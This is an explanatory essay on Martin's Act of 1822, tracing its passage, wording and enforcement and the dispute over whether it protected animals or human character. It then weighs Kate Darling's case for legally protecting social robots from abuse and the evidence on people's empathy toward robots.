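# Martin's Act of 1822 as a precedent for the legal protection of robots and AI

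## How the 1822 Act was passed and what it made a crime

Martin's Act is the common name for a law the British Parliament passed in 1822 to stop people from cruelly beating or ill-treating horses, cattle and sheep. Richard Martin, the member of Parliament for Galway in Ireland, sponsored it. The Act applied to the animals' owners as well as to strangers. Writers on robots and artificial intelligence cite it, along with later animal protection laws, because it limited what people may do to their own property, and some of them want a similar limit for machines.

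There are two kinds of argument for such a law. One gives a direct reason, which is a reason to forbid cruelty for the victim's sake, for example because a beaten horse feels pain. The other, the character argument, holds that the law should forbid cruelty to non-humans because such cruelty makes people crueller to one another. Philosophers call this an indirect duty argument and associate it above all with Immanuel Kant.

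### Animals as property

Before 1822, English law treated an injury to a horse as an injury to the horse's owner. Thomas Erskine, a former Lord Chancellor, told the House of Lords on 15 May 1809 that "animals are considered as property only", according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Abusing an animal was a crime if the abuser acted from malice towards the owner or meant to damage the owner's interest. Otherwise, Erskine said, animals had no protection and no rights.

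The 1798 trial of John Shaw at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, shows how far this went. Shaw's master had refused to lend him a particular horse. Shortly afterwards a witness saw Shaw gripping the horse's tongue and beating its head with the butt of a whip. The horse lay dead near the spot that day, its tongue almost torn out. Nobody doubted that Shaw had done it, but the court acquitted him because the prosecution had not proved malice against the master. Sir Samuel Romilly, a lawyer and law reformer, described the case to the House of Commons in a debate recorded in Hansard's report of 13 June 1809. In the same debate Sir Robert Williams recalled threatening to take a man before a magistrate for savagely beating and spurring a horse. The man answered that the horse was his own and he would treat it as he pleased.

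The rule that saved Shaw protected that man even more, because an owner cannot bear malice against himself. The law may already have covered some cruelty. Erskine believed that cruelty in public was sometimes an indictable offence, and a London alderman later told the Commons that existing acts protected all animals within the capital's parishes. But neither kind of law protected a horse whose owner beat it on a country road.

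An anti-cruelty law closes the gap by punishing cruel treatment no matter who owns the animal. The court considers what the defendant did to the animal and no longer needs to establish what the owner lost or how the defendant felt about the owner.

### The bills that failed, 1800 to 1809

Reformers first tried to ban bull-baiting, in which dogs attacked a tethered bull for a crowd. The Scottish MP William Johnstone Pulteney introduced a bill to do so on 18 April 1800. George Canning, a future prime minister, called it the "most absurd bill" ever put before the Commons and argued that baiting gave its spectators "an athletic, vigorous tone". The bill lost by two votes, as History Today's *A Donkey's Day in Court* recounts. Another baiting bill failed in 1802. Erskine, who had been an MP at the time, thought the promoters had weakened their case by mixing two aims, sparing the animals and stopping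 a pastime that drew labourers away from their masters' work.

Erskine's own bill, in 1809, did not cover sport but would have made "wilful and wanton cruelty" to working and farm animals a misdemeanour. Its preamble gave both a direct reason and the character argument. History Today reports that the bill made only the person who did the harm liable, not the owner, but Erskine told the Lords that its provisions "also reach the owners themselves". A master who ordered his horses driven beyond their strength would be the culprit and the servant a witness, while a servant who acted from his own malice would alone be liable.

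The Lords passed the bill, but in the Commons it was opposed by William Windham, a former Secretary for War and a defender of bull-baiting, whose speech remains the fullest statement of the case against anti-cruelty law. He granted that people have a duty to consider the pain of animals but denied that Parliament should enforce it. Charity and gratitude are duties too, he said, and nobody proposes to punish a rich man who lets a neighbour die for want of a few shillings. He argued that such duties are "imperfect obligations", binding in conscience but too indefinite for a statute. "Humanity" towards animals is a matter of degree, and a man's standard for it changes with his temper and with whether he is judging himself or somebody else, so Windham thought a law based on it would make people "live by an unknown rule".

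Windham then argued that the bill would punish mainly the poor. He gave the example of post-horses, which travellers hired by the stage. A traveller in a hurry tells the post-boy that he will get no money if they arrive late, so the post-boy whips the horses. The innkeeper knows the horses are lame but hires them out to avoid losing the customer. Only the post-boy goes before the magistrate, because he is the one seen with a whip. Windham said nobody would inform on a squire who had ridden his hunter to death. The bill also left hunting, shooting and fishing alone, and he imagined a newspaper with carters' prison sentences in one column and, in the next, a glorious day's hunting in which three horses died. He said it should be called a bill "for harrassing and oppressing certain classes among the lower orders". He expected informers to enjoy it because it let them exercise power and show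 off their virtue at the same time. He also rejected the character argument, saying that cruel sports did not make people cruel and offering the country gentlemen of England as proof.

Supporters had good answers to some of these objections. Romilly pointed out that juries already distinguished ordinary severity from cruelty when a master beat an apprentice or a father beat a child, and he saw no reason why they could not do the same when the victim was a horse. William Wilberforce, the anti-slavery campaigner, complained that opponents would have called a wider bill excessive and now called a narrow one inadequate. The supporters had a much weaker answer to the objection about class. Erskine could show that his bill legally applied to rich owners, but not that anybody would report them.

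The Commons voted 40 to 27 that day to take the bill into committee. It was late when a member demanded a count, and the House adjourned because no more than eighteen members were still there. Two days later, members rejected the bill by 37 votes to 27 (Hansard, 15 June 1809).

### Martin's bills of 1821 and 1822

Martin first tried to pass a bill in 1821. It reached committee on 1 June, and Hansard reports a short, scornful discussion that day. When an alderman moved to add asses to the bill, laughter drowned out part of his speech. Another member predicted that somebody would soon want to protect dogs, and someone called out "and cats". The economist David Ricardo thought it pointless to legislate while so much barbarity went on in fishing and hunting. One sympathetic member hoped that ridicule would not make Martin give up. The Attorney-General complained that Martin was bringing "a new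 principle" into criminal law, which was largely true of England.

One speaker also objected that the bill would punish servants and leave owners untouched, though owners were often cruel in entering their horses in matches to cover great distances at speed. Lord Binning suggested that it should cover an owner's cruelty equally. The bill survived an attempt to kill it by 34 votes to 31 and passed the Commons, but it failed in the Lords.

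The next year Martin tried again, and the House laughed again when he described a staged fight between a monkey and a dog that left both animals dying of their wounds. By most accounts he was a funny man who used the mood rather than resenting it. At the second reading the Attorney-General moved to postpone the bill for six months, the customary way to defeat one, and gave no reasons. Hansard's *Ill Treatment of Cattle Bill* records that Martin answered the old complaint of vagueness by asking whether anyone could define the excessive correction of an apprentice. He said he had no objection to people beating a horse, only to their treating it inhumanly. The bill passed that stage by 29 votes to 18.

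The bill was still in some danger at its third reading on 7 June. Thomas Fowell Buxton, who was sympathetic to the cause, advised Martin to withdraw it and bring in a better one. A member who was a magistrate said he would not know what to do with a post-boy accused of riding too hard. James Scarlett, a barrister, could not see where to draw the line and wondered why there should be no penalty for boiling lobsters or eating oysters alive. Martin replied that he thought he had the majority and would press on, and according to Hansard, the House passed the bill. The Lords then passed it with Erskine's support, and the Act received royal assent on 22 July 1822.

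### The text

The main clause of *An Act to Prevent the Cruel and Improper Treatment of Cattle* applies to "any person or persons" who "wantonly and cruelly beat, abuse, or ill-treat" a horse, mare, gelding, mule, ass, ox, cow, heifer, steer, sheep, "or other Cattle". It does not list dogs, cats or wild animals.

The Act does not define "wantonly and cruelly". Because it required both, a hard blow was not an offence if it served some purpose for the driver. Martin's text left out the requirement of malice in Erskine's bill, which had said "wantonly and maliciously". In 1821 a member had criticised the existing law for requiring proof of malice, however brutal the conduct.

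A case began when somebody swore a complaint before a justice of the peace or other magistrate. The magistrate could issue a summons or warrant, hear witnesses on oath, and convict without a jury, either on their evidence or on the accused's confession. The fine ran from ten shillings to five pounds and went to the Crown, so informers earned nothing. An offender who would not or could not pay at once went to prison, without bail, for up to three months. Because prison was a penalty for not paying, a convicted gentleman could always avoid it by paying the fine, but a carter might not be able to, which is close to what Windham had feared.

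The remaining clauses limit the risks on both sides:

- The prosecution had to begin within ten days of the offence.
- An offender who had served time for not paying no longer owed the fine.
- The magistrate's decision was final, and no higher court could call it up for review.
- If the magistrate thought a complaint "frivolous or vexatious", he could order the complainant to pay the accused up to twenty shillings.
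- Anyone sued for something done under the Act could recover triple costs if the suit failed.

The Act's legal novelty is that it never uses the word "owner". "Any person" includes the man who bought the horse, so the reply that Sir Robert Williams had heard on the road was no longer a defence. A servant could also no longer escape, as Shaw had, on the ground that he bore his master no grudge. The wording removed the doubt that members had raised in 1821 about whether the bill covered owners.

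The Act otherwise left property law unchanged. Owners could still sell, work and slaughter their animals. The Act imposed no duty to feed them and gave magistrates no power to take an animal from a convicted owner.

### Enforcement

Parliament appointed nobody to enforce the Act, so private citizens had to bring the cases, and Martin brought many himself. The most famous case probably did not happen, at least not as people usually tell it. In that version, Martin prosecuted a costermonger, or street seller, called Bill Burns (or Burn) for beating his donkey, and won by leading the injured donkey into the courtroom. History Today gives this version, and BRANCH, a reference site on nineteenth-century Britain, calls the case "the first known prosecution for animal cruelty in the world" and dates the well-known painting of the scene to the time of the trial.

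The Israeli lawyer Lior Harish searched British law reports and newspaper archives for Burn and found no such defendant. The earliest case he could document in *The trial of Bill Burn* (Harish, 2025) is that of Charles Wilsden. London papers of 8 August 1822 reported that Martin had appeared at the Guildhall the evening before with two costermongers, their donkey and their cart in custody. Wilsden more or less confessed, explaining that the donkey had a foal at home and did not want to leave it to go to market. The magistrate convicted and fined him, then cancelled the fine at Martin's request.

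The name and the courtroom scene come from a comic song that Jacob Beuler wrote later that year, in which the donkey cocks its ears as if to plead its own cause. The artist of the 1838 painting acknowledged the song as his source. Harish's identification of Burn with Wilsden is a reasonable inference. His argument that the donkey did not appear in court is stronger, because the newspapers mentioned that Martin had produced the stick and would almost certainly have mentioned a donkey too. Wilsden's prosecution, just over two weeks after royal assent, is the earliest documented, but there may have been earlier ones.

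Courts used the Act, and Sentient Media's *Martin's Act at 200* counts sixty-three convictions in the first year. According to Hansard's report of 24 March 1825, a supporter told the Commons that people who had called the Act useless before it passed now agreed that it was "most beneficial", and a London alderman credited it with great good at Smithfield, the city's cattle market. Buxton, who had wanted the bill withdrawn, later said that it had ended half the cruelty of former times, a remark that *Martin's Act agreed July 1822* (2022) quotes with emphasis on "half". All three supported the Act, and none had figures for cruelty before and after it.

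On 16 June 1824 Martin, Wilberforce and about twenty others met at Old Slaughter's Coffee House in London and founded the Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (SPCA), largely because bringing cases was still difficult. It became the Royal Society, or RSPCA, in 1840. For years its members argued over whether to pay inspectors to look for offences.

Martin failed to widen the list of animals. When he proposed extending protection to dogs, cats and monkeys, a member asked whether he included rats, and he said he did not (Hansard, 11 February 1824). The omission of bulls was a more serious gap. In 1827 six men from Dudley stood trial under the Act for beating a bull, possibly in a baiting. The court acquitted them because the list did not name bulls, according to notes on the Bill Burn song at jonwilks.online. The omission may have been deliberate, though the notes treat it as an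 oversight. Erskine had put a bull on his list in 1809, and he acknowledged to the Lords that some of his bill's supporters were uneasy about what it would mean for bull-baiting.

### Replacement in 1835

The *Cruelty to Animals Act* of 1835 added bulls, calves, lambs, dogs and "any other Cattle or domestic Animal" to the list of protected animals, and "torture" to the forbidden acts. It set a penalty of up to five pounds a day for keeping a place to bait or fight animals, including wild ones. It also addressed the starving of impounded animals and of worn-out horses awaiting slaughter, two abuses that Erskine had described in 1809. Whoever impounded an animal now had to feed it, and if it went more than twenty-four hours without enough food, anyone could enter the pound and feed it without committing trespass. Horse slaughterers had to kill the horses within three days and feed them until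 then.

The penalty for ordinary cruelty fell to between five and forty shillings, with a shorter prison term for those who did not pay. Half of each fine now went to the person who brought the case, although Erskine had boasted a quarter of a century earlier that his bill would "stimulate no mercenary informers".

Martin's Act was repealed in 1835, though some reference works give 1849. The first section of the 1835 Act cites the 1822 Act by its full title and repeals it, declaring it "null and void to all Intents and Purposes" except for offences already committed and penalties still owing. The 1849 Act was a later replacement.

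### Was it the first?

Many people have called Martin's Act the first law of its kind anywhere. The head of the RSPCA, writing in PoliticsHome, called it "the first piece of animal welfare law in recorded history". Elena Casale, in a prize-winning student essay of 2023, calls the United Kingdom the first country to legislate for animals. Windham had made a similar assumption in 1809, when he said that no country had ever tried to regulate the treatment of animals except where it harmed people.

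He was wrong by at least 174 years, because in 1635 the Irish Parliament outlawed ploughing with the plough tied to a horse's tail and pulling the wool off living sheep. Farmers did these things to their own animals, so the law applied to owners too, but it banned only those two practices. The colony of Massachusetts adopted a broader ban in 1641. Its code prohibited "any Tirranny or Crueltie" towards animals kept for human use, but stated no penalty. The closest earlier law to Martin's Act was passed in Maine in 1821. It created very nearly the same offence, making it a crime to beat horses or cattle cruelly, punishable by fine or jail.

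Martin's Act can defensibly be called the first statute of the British Parliament to make cruelty to animals a crime in general terms, whoever owned them. The usual claim that it was the first such law of any kind is wrong, and Maine's earlier law casts doubt even on Sentient Media's narrower claim that it was the first "in a modern democracy". Within two years, the Act also led to a lasting society whose members brought cases.

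## Whether the Act was meant to protect animals or to improve people

Parliament never explained why it passed Martin's Act. *An Act to Prevent the Cruel and Improper Treatment of Cattle* opens by declaring it "expedient" to prevent such treatment and goes straight on to the offence. Parliament could have found this expedient either to spare the animals or to improve their drivers. Historians have therefore looked at the arguments of the time and at what the promoters told Parliament, but they disagree about which aim the legislators had.

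### Cruelty as bad for people

The argument that cruelty to animals corrupts people's character was old and respectable by 1822. John Locke warned in a 1693 book on education that children who torment animals will gradually "harden their minds even towards men". William Hogarth illustrated the idea in his 1751 prints *The Four Stages of Cruelty*. Tom Nero tortures a dog as a boy, beats a collapsed horse as a coachman, and then murders his pregnant lover. He is hanged, and surgeons dissect his body. But Hogarth also wrote that he made the prints in the hope of preventing the cruel treatment of "poor Animals" in London's streets, a reason that concerns the animals themselves.

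Immanuel Kant gave the argument its most exact form, in lectures of the 1780s and in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). It has four steps:

1. Only persons, meaning beings who can reason about what they ought to do, can place others under a duty. Animals cannot, so nobody owes an animal anything. A man who shoots his faithful dog because it is too old to work does the dog no wrong.
2. Animals do feel pain, though, and show it much as people do. Somebody who treats them cruelly gets used to ignoring the signs, and this dulls the sympathy that helps people behave well to one another.
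3. Everyone has a duty to humanity, in himself as well as in others, to keep that sympathy alive.
4. So everyone has a duty not to be cruel to animals, but owes it to human beings.

Kant used Hogarth's prints as an illustration in his lectures. He allowed people to kill animals quickly and to work them within their strength, but condemned painful experiments done only out of curiosity. His conclusion depends on his second step, a claim about psychology that Windham had denied in 1809.

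Locke and Hogarth had already given English reformers the idea that cruelty to animals makes people cruel to each other, so they did not need Kant for it. Buxton chaired the meeting that founded the SPCA in June 1824, and *The Times* reported the next day that he wanted to spread "moral feeling" among "the lower orders of the people", so that they would think and act like their superiors. Martin spoke more broadly of wanting to "alter the moral feeling of the community", as quoted in *‘Humanity Dick’ and the founding of the RSPCA* (Lyons, 2022).

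Neither statement shows which reason came first. A society might try to improve drovers for the sake of the drovers and their neighbours, as in Kant's argument, or because better drovers would stop hurting oxen even when nobody was looking. The second motive would reverse Kant's argument by making the improvement of people a means of protecting animals.

### Cruelty as bad for animals

Humphry Primatt, a clergyman, gave the direct reason in *The Duty of Mercy and the Sin of Cruelty to Brute Animals* (1776). "Pain is pain", he wrote, whether a man or a beast suffers it. He thought that a man's greater mental powers give him no right to torment a beast, just as a white man's colour gives him no right to tyrannise over a black man. Some writers even argued that animals deserved more care because they had no soul. Henry Salt, in *Animals' Rights Considered in Relation to Social Progress* (1922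 edition), quotes an "old writer" who called cruelty to a brute "an injury irreparable", because no future life could make up for it.

In a footnote published in 1789, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that animals deserve protection from cruelty because they can suffer. A grown horse or dog is more rational than a newborn baby, so he thought a lack of reason could not justify leaving a creature to the whim of a tormentor. The question, he wrote, was "not, Can they reason? nor, Can they talk? but, Can they suffer?" Bentham still thought it acceptable to eat animals, since they do not dread their deaths in advance and a butcher may kill them less painfully than nature would. Erskine later told the Lords much the same.

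Bentham also used the character argument. In another passage that Salt quotes, he suggested that gladiator shows had helped make the Romans ferocious in their civil wars, and he wanted legislators to forbid cruelty to animals "for the same reason". A few lines later he asked, "Why should the law refuse its protection to any sensitive being?" He evidently saw no tension between the two arguments, and neither did most reformers.

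### What Erskine and Martin told Parliament

Erskine's speech of 1809 is the fullest statement by any promoter, and the first reason he gave was to protect animals for their own sake. He argued that God had given people dominion over animals as a "moral trust". As evidence, he said that animals have organs and feelings for their own enjoyment, including "the sense of pain and pleasure", as well as qualities useful to man. He concluded that they were "created indeed for our use, but not for our abuse".

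Erskine treated the benefit to people as secondary, a reward for doing right. He expected mercy to animals to "come abundantly round in its consequences to the whole human race", because people who practise it where they have no rivals or grudges will be gentler with one another. He was thinking particularly of the poor, whose outrages he blamed more on thoughtlessness than on malice. His draft preamble likewise called the abuse of animals "highly unjust and immoral" before adding that it tends "to harden the heart", according to Hansard.

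He sometimes overstated his case. He challenged anyone to name a way of abusing an animal that did not go against its owner's interest, but then described dealers who bought dying horses after calculating how many days of torture would yield a profit. If the dealers had calculated correctly, appealing to their self-interest could not have protected those horses.

Much less evidence survives of Martin's reasons. Hansard's short report of the 1821 committee debate includes many objections to his bill but no reasons from Martin. According to Hansard, he said at the second reading in 1822 that he would "protect the animal from being inhumanly treated". At the third, he said he was satisfied of the bill's "propriety and justice". The nearest he came to the character argument was a remark in *The Times* that animal fights could please only "the lowest and the vilest of mankind". He insulted the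 audience but did not claim that the fights had made them vile. However, parliamentary reports of the period were summaries, so he may have said more.

The argument about human character became much more prominent when Martin turned to blood sports. In the debate of 21 May 1823 on his bill against bull-baiting and dog-fights, William Smith, an MP who supported him, said that baiting kept up "a brutal ferocity" among the lower classes. To members who asked why hunting should be exempt, Smith answered that a huntsman would be happier if the fox felt nothing, whereas a spectator at a baiting enjoys it more the more the animal suffers. Both sides had poor evidence on whether baiting and dog-fights brutalised people. Sir Matthew Ridley had watched such fights when he was young and did not think they had made him ferocious. Buxton replied with the case of a boy whom dog-fights and the company there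 had ruined. According to Hansard, the House refused to let Martin bring in the bill, by 47 votes to 18.

On 11 February 1824 Martin proposed two measures and defended them differently. The first would have extended the 1822 Act to dogs, cats and other animals. He described what the animals suffered, including a dog scalded with a kettle and others rubbed with oil of vitriol (sulphuric acid), and the House gave him leave to bring in the bill. The second would have banned bear-baiting and similar sports, which he said involved cruelties that "depraved the morals of the people". Robert Peel, the Home Secretary, answered that members who hunted and shot could not decently ban the sports of the poor as cruel. But he said he would have considered a ban if Martin had alleged that baiting caused riots or drew disorderly characters. Martin withdrew the motion, according to Hansard's report of the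 second debate.

Fifteen days later Martin moved for a committee to inquire whether cruel sports corrupted the morals of the people. He said that animals under human protection were entitled to kindness. Even if they had no such right, he argued, the sports should be suppressed because they corrupted morals and endangered good order, and he "particularly founded his motion" on this ground. It looks very much as though he had adopted the argument that Peel had offered him. He added a third argument, that humane people were distressed merely to know that such sports went on. Peel was unmoved, saying that the poor take their morals from the rich and that Parliament should start with the educated spectators. The House rejected the motion without a count, according to Hansard's report of 26 February 1824.

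Martin seems to have been willing to use whichever reason would get him a vote. In 1825 he told the Commons that animals deserved protection "either in their own right, or as the property" of their owners. In the same debate John Lockhart, who admired the 1822 Act but advised Martin not to take it any further, said it had "consecrated the principle" that Parliament should protect animals and had already improved "the manners of the people". Parliament first stated its reasons in 1835, when it replaced the Act. The preamble to the *Cruelty to Animals Act* cites both "the Sufferings of dumb Animals" and "the Demoralization of the People", as well as danger to lives and property.

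Little in the record suggests that the character argument got the 1822 Act through. Martin's supporters relied on it most in 1823 and 1824, for measures against blood sports, and those measures failed. The bill that passed dealt with the beating of working animals, and the recorded reasons for it mostly concern the animals themselves. This evidence is weak because only 47 members voted at the second reading and hardly any of them explained their votes.

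### The historians' dispute

Three influential books of the 1980s are the usual sources for the view that reformers mainly wanted to discipline the working class: Brian Harrison's *Peaceable Kingdom* (1982), Keith Thomas's *Man and the Natural World* (1983) and Harriet Ritvo's *The Animal Estate* (1987). Substantial evidence supports this view. Magistrates punished many poor men for beating animals in public, where it upset respectable passers-by, while the field sports of the rich went on as before. Ritvo also showed that reformers readily saw cruelty as a vice of the lower classes, and Buxton's words at the SPCA's first meeting fit her account well.

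Diana Donald disputes this reading in *Women Against Cruelty* (2020). In an approving review, *Genuine Concern for Animals in England's Nineteenth-Century Animal Protection Movement* (2023), the legal historian Angela Fernandez reads the book as arguing against the thesis that animal protection was "really about" controlling workers. This description is a little unfair to Thomas, who also traced a growing body of eighteenth-century writing on what animals feel.

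Donald accepts that class prejudice existed but denies that reforming lower-class morals was the early society's main object. Upper-class men also went to cock-fights and dog-fights, so a campaign against those sports was not aimed only at the poor. Martin himself had complained that boys from Westminster School were too often at the local baiting pit. The society's members differed in politics, religion and class, and had no single programme. Most of the ordinary members were women. They made most of the one-off gifts and from the 1860s gave far more than the men did, but the men who ran the society largely kept them out of its decisions.

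Some of these women's concerns are hard to explain as a wish for orderly streets. Workers pushed sheep and cattle through open cellar doors to the slaughterer below, and the fall often crippled them. When women proposed ramps or straw, critics joked about lowering rams down a chaise longue with a pillow at the end. Anna Sewell's novel *Black Beauty* (1877) attacked the bearing rein, a strap that forced a carriage horse to hold its head high and strained its neck and windpipe. Fashionable ladies were said to be especially fond of the rein, so Sewell was not singling out carters.

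Donald makes a good case that many people in the movement cared about the animals. But much of her evidence comes from the decades after 1822 and concerns women, who could not vote for members of Parliament or become members themselves. That evidence helps explain why people later paid to have the law enforced, but not why the Commons passed it.

According to Donald, whom Fernandez quotes, John Stuart Mill presumed that the activists' real concern was animal suffering and that their talk of social benefits was "merely a stratagem for winning over a sceptical public". Fernandez adds that the legal biographer Lord Campbell similarly judged arguments from public morality to be a practical way round the objection that the law interfered with private property. Martin's conduct in February 1824 fits this interpretation.

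In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), Mill regretted that "metaphysical scruples" about the authority of government led many warm supporters of anti-cruelty laws to justify them by their benefits to human beings. The word "scruples" suggests that this argument was sincere rather than tactical. These supporters may have cared about the animals and still believed that the state could punish a man only for conduct that endangered other people. If so, they were motivated by concern for the animals but justified the laws by their effect on human character.

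### What this means for unfeeling machines

If Parliament passed Martin's Act to protect people's character, the Act is a precedent for protecting things that feel nothing. On this view, a horse's pain matters only because ignoring it damages people's character. A legislator who believed that beating a lifelike machine had the same effect would have the same reason to forbid it. Legislators who voted for the bill on these grounds would have accepted that the state may protect an owner's character by restricting what he does with his property, even when the property has no interests.

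If the character argument was a tactic on behalf of creatures that everybody knew could suffer, the precedent for unfeeling machines is much weaker. Salt understood the Act this way. He called it an "invaluable precedent" and asked why Parliament, having protected some animals, should not protect more. His argument extends easily from horses to dogs and bears, because they feel and have characters of their own. It would not extend to a machine unless somebody showed that it had feelings too.

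Erskine asked the Lords to imagine that animals had "no sensibility to pain or pleasure" and were "mere animated matter", built only to serve human purposes. He said it would then be difficult to maintain that dominion over them was a trust, except in the sense that people should make the best use of their property. He did not ask whether cruelty to such things might still harden the heart, though the preamble to his bill leaves room to argue that it would. But the duty he described to the Lords was based on the animal's capacity to feel.

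## Kate Darling's case for protecting social robots, 2012 to 2021

A robot pet, built to serve people and unable to feel, comes close to what Erskine called "mere animated matter". Kate Darling, a researcher in law and robotics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has argued that the law might one day protect such machines from abuse, even by their owners. She presented the idea at the *We Robot 2012* conference in Miami in a paper listed as "Extending Legal Rights to Social Robots" (University of Miami School of Law, 2012). She later changed "rights" to the more modest "protection", and the paper appeared as a book chapter in 2016 under the title *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (Darling, 2012).

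In September 2012, Darling explained the argument to general readers on the website of IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, in an article also called *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*. She argued from animal abuse laws in general and did not name Martin's Act. Her main legal example was the modern American bans on slaughtering horses for meat.

### From attachment to law

Darling starts with people's tendency to attribute intentions and feelings to objects that have bodies and move by themselves, a habit called anthropomorphism. The US military once tested a robot, modelled on a six-legged stick insect, that cleared landmines by treading on them. It lost a leg in each explosion and dragged itself on with the rest, until the colonel in charge stopped the test and called it inhumane. Unlike that robot, social robots are designed to win sympathy, with faces, sounds and gestures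 that people read as emotion.

People seem to respond this way even when they know how the machine works. Owners of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, told researchers that they put it out of the room while they changed their clothes. MIT students hung a curtain between themselves and Kismet, a robot face, because its expressions distracted them. Darling also cites the psychologist Sherry Turkle, who argues that a child chooses when to pretend a doll is alive, but that people have less choice about responding to a robot that demands attention.

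Darling next argues that animal protection laws follow human attachment more closely than biology. Many Americans eat cows without concern but are appalled at the idea of eating horses, though no biological difference justifies this. Early campaigns to save the whales interested few people until recordings of whale song reached the public. People who dislike seeing a kitten held by its tail may object because it hurts the kitten, or because the kitten's reaction looks like suffering and upsets them. Darling suspects that the second reason explains more of animal protection law than people like to admit.

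When people care enough about an animal, they sometimes want to protect every animal of that kind, including those that belong to somebody else. That is why the law restricts how farmers treat their chickens and how owners treat their dogs. Darling reasons that enough attachment to robots could produce similar laws.

Darling expected many readers to oppose protecting things that cannot suffer, so she added an argument about character. Parents stop a toddler from kicking a robot pet partly because it was expensive, but also because the child might go on to kick the cat. A general law could keep a child from seeing older children "torturing" the kind of robot she loves at home. For adults, Darling extended Kant's argument that people who treat animals inhumanely become inhumane themselves.

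These two reasons would justify different laws. A law based on people's attachment to robots could leave out the ones they dislike, such as Marty, a googly-eyed machine that patrols American grocery stores looking for spills. Darling told the philosopher Evan Selinger that shoppers hate it, in the interview *How We Treat Animals Will Inform Our Future With Robots* (Selinger, 2021). A law meant to protect human conduct would have to cover any robot that reacts as if hurt, even if nobody was fond of it.

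Darling was predicting such laws more than recommending them. She called her analysis "descriptive" in the abstract that barnoldlaw reproduced in *Silicon Rights* (2012), and hoped it would give others a basis for deciding what the law ought to do. One difficulty she listed was that legislators would have to define a social robot. She suggested an object with a body and "a certain degree of autonomous behavior", designed specifically to interact socially with humans. She saw that this definition might be too broad, and that it would exclude the landmine robot, which people pitied even though it wasn't designed for social interaction. The definition also excludes chatbots, which have no body.

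Lawmakers would then have to define mistreatment, which Darling thought they could mostly do by analogy with animal abuse. The law would cost money to enforce, and its limits on what owners could do with their property might also distort the market and discourage investment in research.

### Whether animal law follows attachment

Martin's Act fits this account badly. If attachment had decided which animals to protect, Parliament would have started with pets, but the Act left out dogs and cats. Biology does not explain the list either, because the Act also omitted bulls, which feel a blow as much as cows do. Parliament mostly chose animals according to how people used them.

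Darling's examples support a narrower claim than the one she makes. Americans' affection for horses explains why horses get more protection than cows, but people generally believe both can feel pain. Attachment may determine which suffering creatures the law favours, but may not be enough to extend protection to something that does not suffer. The philosopher Tobias Flattery, in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights* (2023), defends much of Darling's position but accepts that animal protection laws usually rest on the view that animals are sentient, meaning that they can feel pleasure and pain.

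Laws protecting flags are a better precedent for Darling on this point. Some criminal codes punish people for desecrating national flags or religious objects, as Anil Ozturk notes in *The Almost People* (2022), a doctoral thesis on robots and the law. Nobody thinks flags have feelings, but legislators protect them because of what they mean to people, and could protect robot dogs for the same reason. The case for protecting robots would then depend on how much weight the law should give to people's feelings about somebody else's property, and would have little to do with the history of animal protection.

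### What people did when told to hurt a robot

Darling's best-known evidence comes from a LIFT conference workshop that Robohub's *Giving rights to robots* (2013) describes as a "torture session". She gave groups of participants a Pleo, a robot baby dinosaur, and let them play with it for about forty-five minutes. After a break she told them to punish it, which made them uncomfortable, and then to destroy it. Flattery recounts that everyone refused.

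Smithsonian Magazine's *Should Robots Have Rights?* quotes a BBC report that Darling handed out weapons, including a hatchet, and offered the participants the chance to save their own dinosaur by killing somebody else's. They still refused. She then announced that she would have all the robots destroyed unless somebody killed one, and a man reluctantly stepped forward and struck a Pleo with the hatchet. The room went silent for a few seconds. There were six robots, according to *Kate darling on robot ethics* (Zuckerman, 2013), so the group gave up one to save five.

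This was a demonstration with no comparison group. The participants were around other people and holding an expensive toy that wasn't theirs, and some might have been just as reluctant to destroy a borrowed laptop. The ending fits both readings, because sacrificing one dinosaur to save five makes sense whether participants saw them as pets or only as expensive objects.

In 2015, Darling, Palash Nandy and Cynthia Breazeal ran an experiment that dealt with this problem better. They looked at whether people hesitated before striking a Hexbug Nano, a tiny toy robot that scuttles like an insect. Flattery reports that people responded with more empathy when the experimenters presented the toy as having a mental life, including an emotional profile. The story did not change the toy's price, so price cannot explain the difference.

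Other researchers found similar reactions to different robots. In two studies from 2007, Christoph Bartneck and his collaborators found that people were more reluctant to hit or switch off robots that simulated intelligence and emotion. In 2009, Laurel Riek's team showed people videos of robots being treated harshly, and viewers felt more for the humanlike ones. In 2015, Boston Dynamics released a video of an employee kicking its robot dog, Spot, to show how well it keeps its balance. Many viewers were uncomfortable or angry, though nobody thought Spot could suffer.

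Together these results are good evidence that people respond to lifelike robots with real empathy even though they know the robots feel nothing. They do not show that hurting robots makes anyone crueller, because the researchers measured only how people felt about a robot or how readily they would hit it. A test of the character argument would have to measure whether people who regularly hit robots go on to treat other people worse.

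### Whether cruelty to robots spreads to people

Flattery reduces the character argument for robots to two premises. The first is that people who regularly treat lifelike robots badly become more likely to treat humans badly. The second is that people ought to avoid whatever makes them more likely to treat humans badly. He assumes the second premise. The first is a psychological claim that needs evidence, and he knew of no study that showed such a causal link. Darling told Selinger in 2021 that "we just don't have the empirical answers yet".

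Without direct evidence, both sides argue from comparisons. Sceptics point to violent video games. The American Psychological Association concluded in 2020 that playing them is associated with more aggression and less empathy, but other studies find no such link, and nobody has established that the games cause serious violence. Selinger thinks most players keep the game separate from the rest of life. Flattery answers that researchers could hardly have found a link to serious violence even if one exists, because no ethics board would approve an experiment that gave people the means and opportunity to commit assault.

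Defenders of the argument prefer to compare robots with animals, where the correlation with violence against people is stronger. Ozturk cites an analysis of Chicago police records in which 65 per cent of people arrested for animal cruelty were later arrested for violence against a person. That figure is high, but it would be more informative alongside the rate for people arrested for other offences, who may also be violent more often than average. It also does not show that cruelty to animals leads to violence against people, as the philosopher Paula Sweeney has argued. Somebody who already lacks empathy might well hurt both. Flattery concedes that this probably explains some cases. He replies that abusing animals could still entrench the lack of empathy, which is plausible, but he offers no evidence that it does.

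Flattery argues that animals are the closer comparison because a robot, like a dog, is physically present and reacts to a kick. But robots are more like video games in that the person kicking knows nothing is being hurt, whereas somebody who beats a dog has to disregard pain he believes is real. If disregarding pain they believe is real is what corrupts people, the Chicago figures have no bearing on robots. The figures are relevant only if people can also harden themselves by ignoring the outward signs of pain, and no experiment has settled whether they can.

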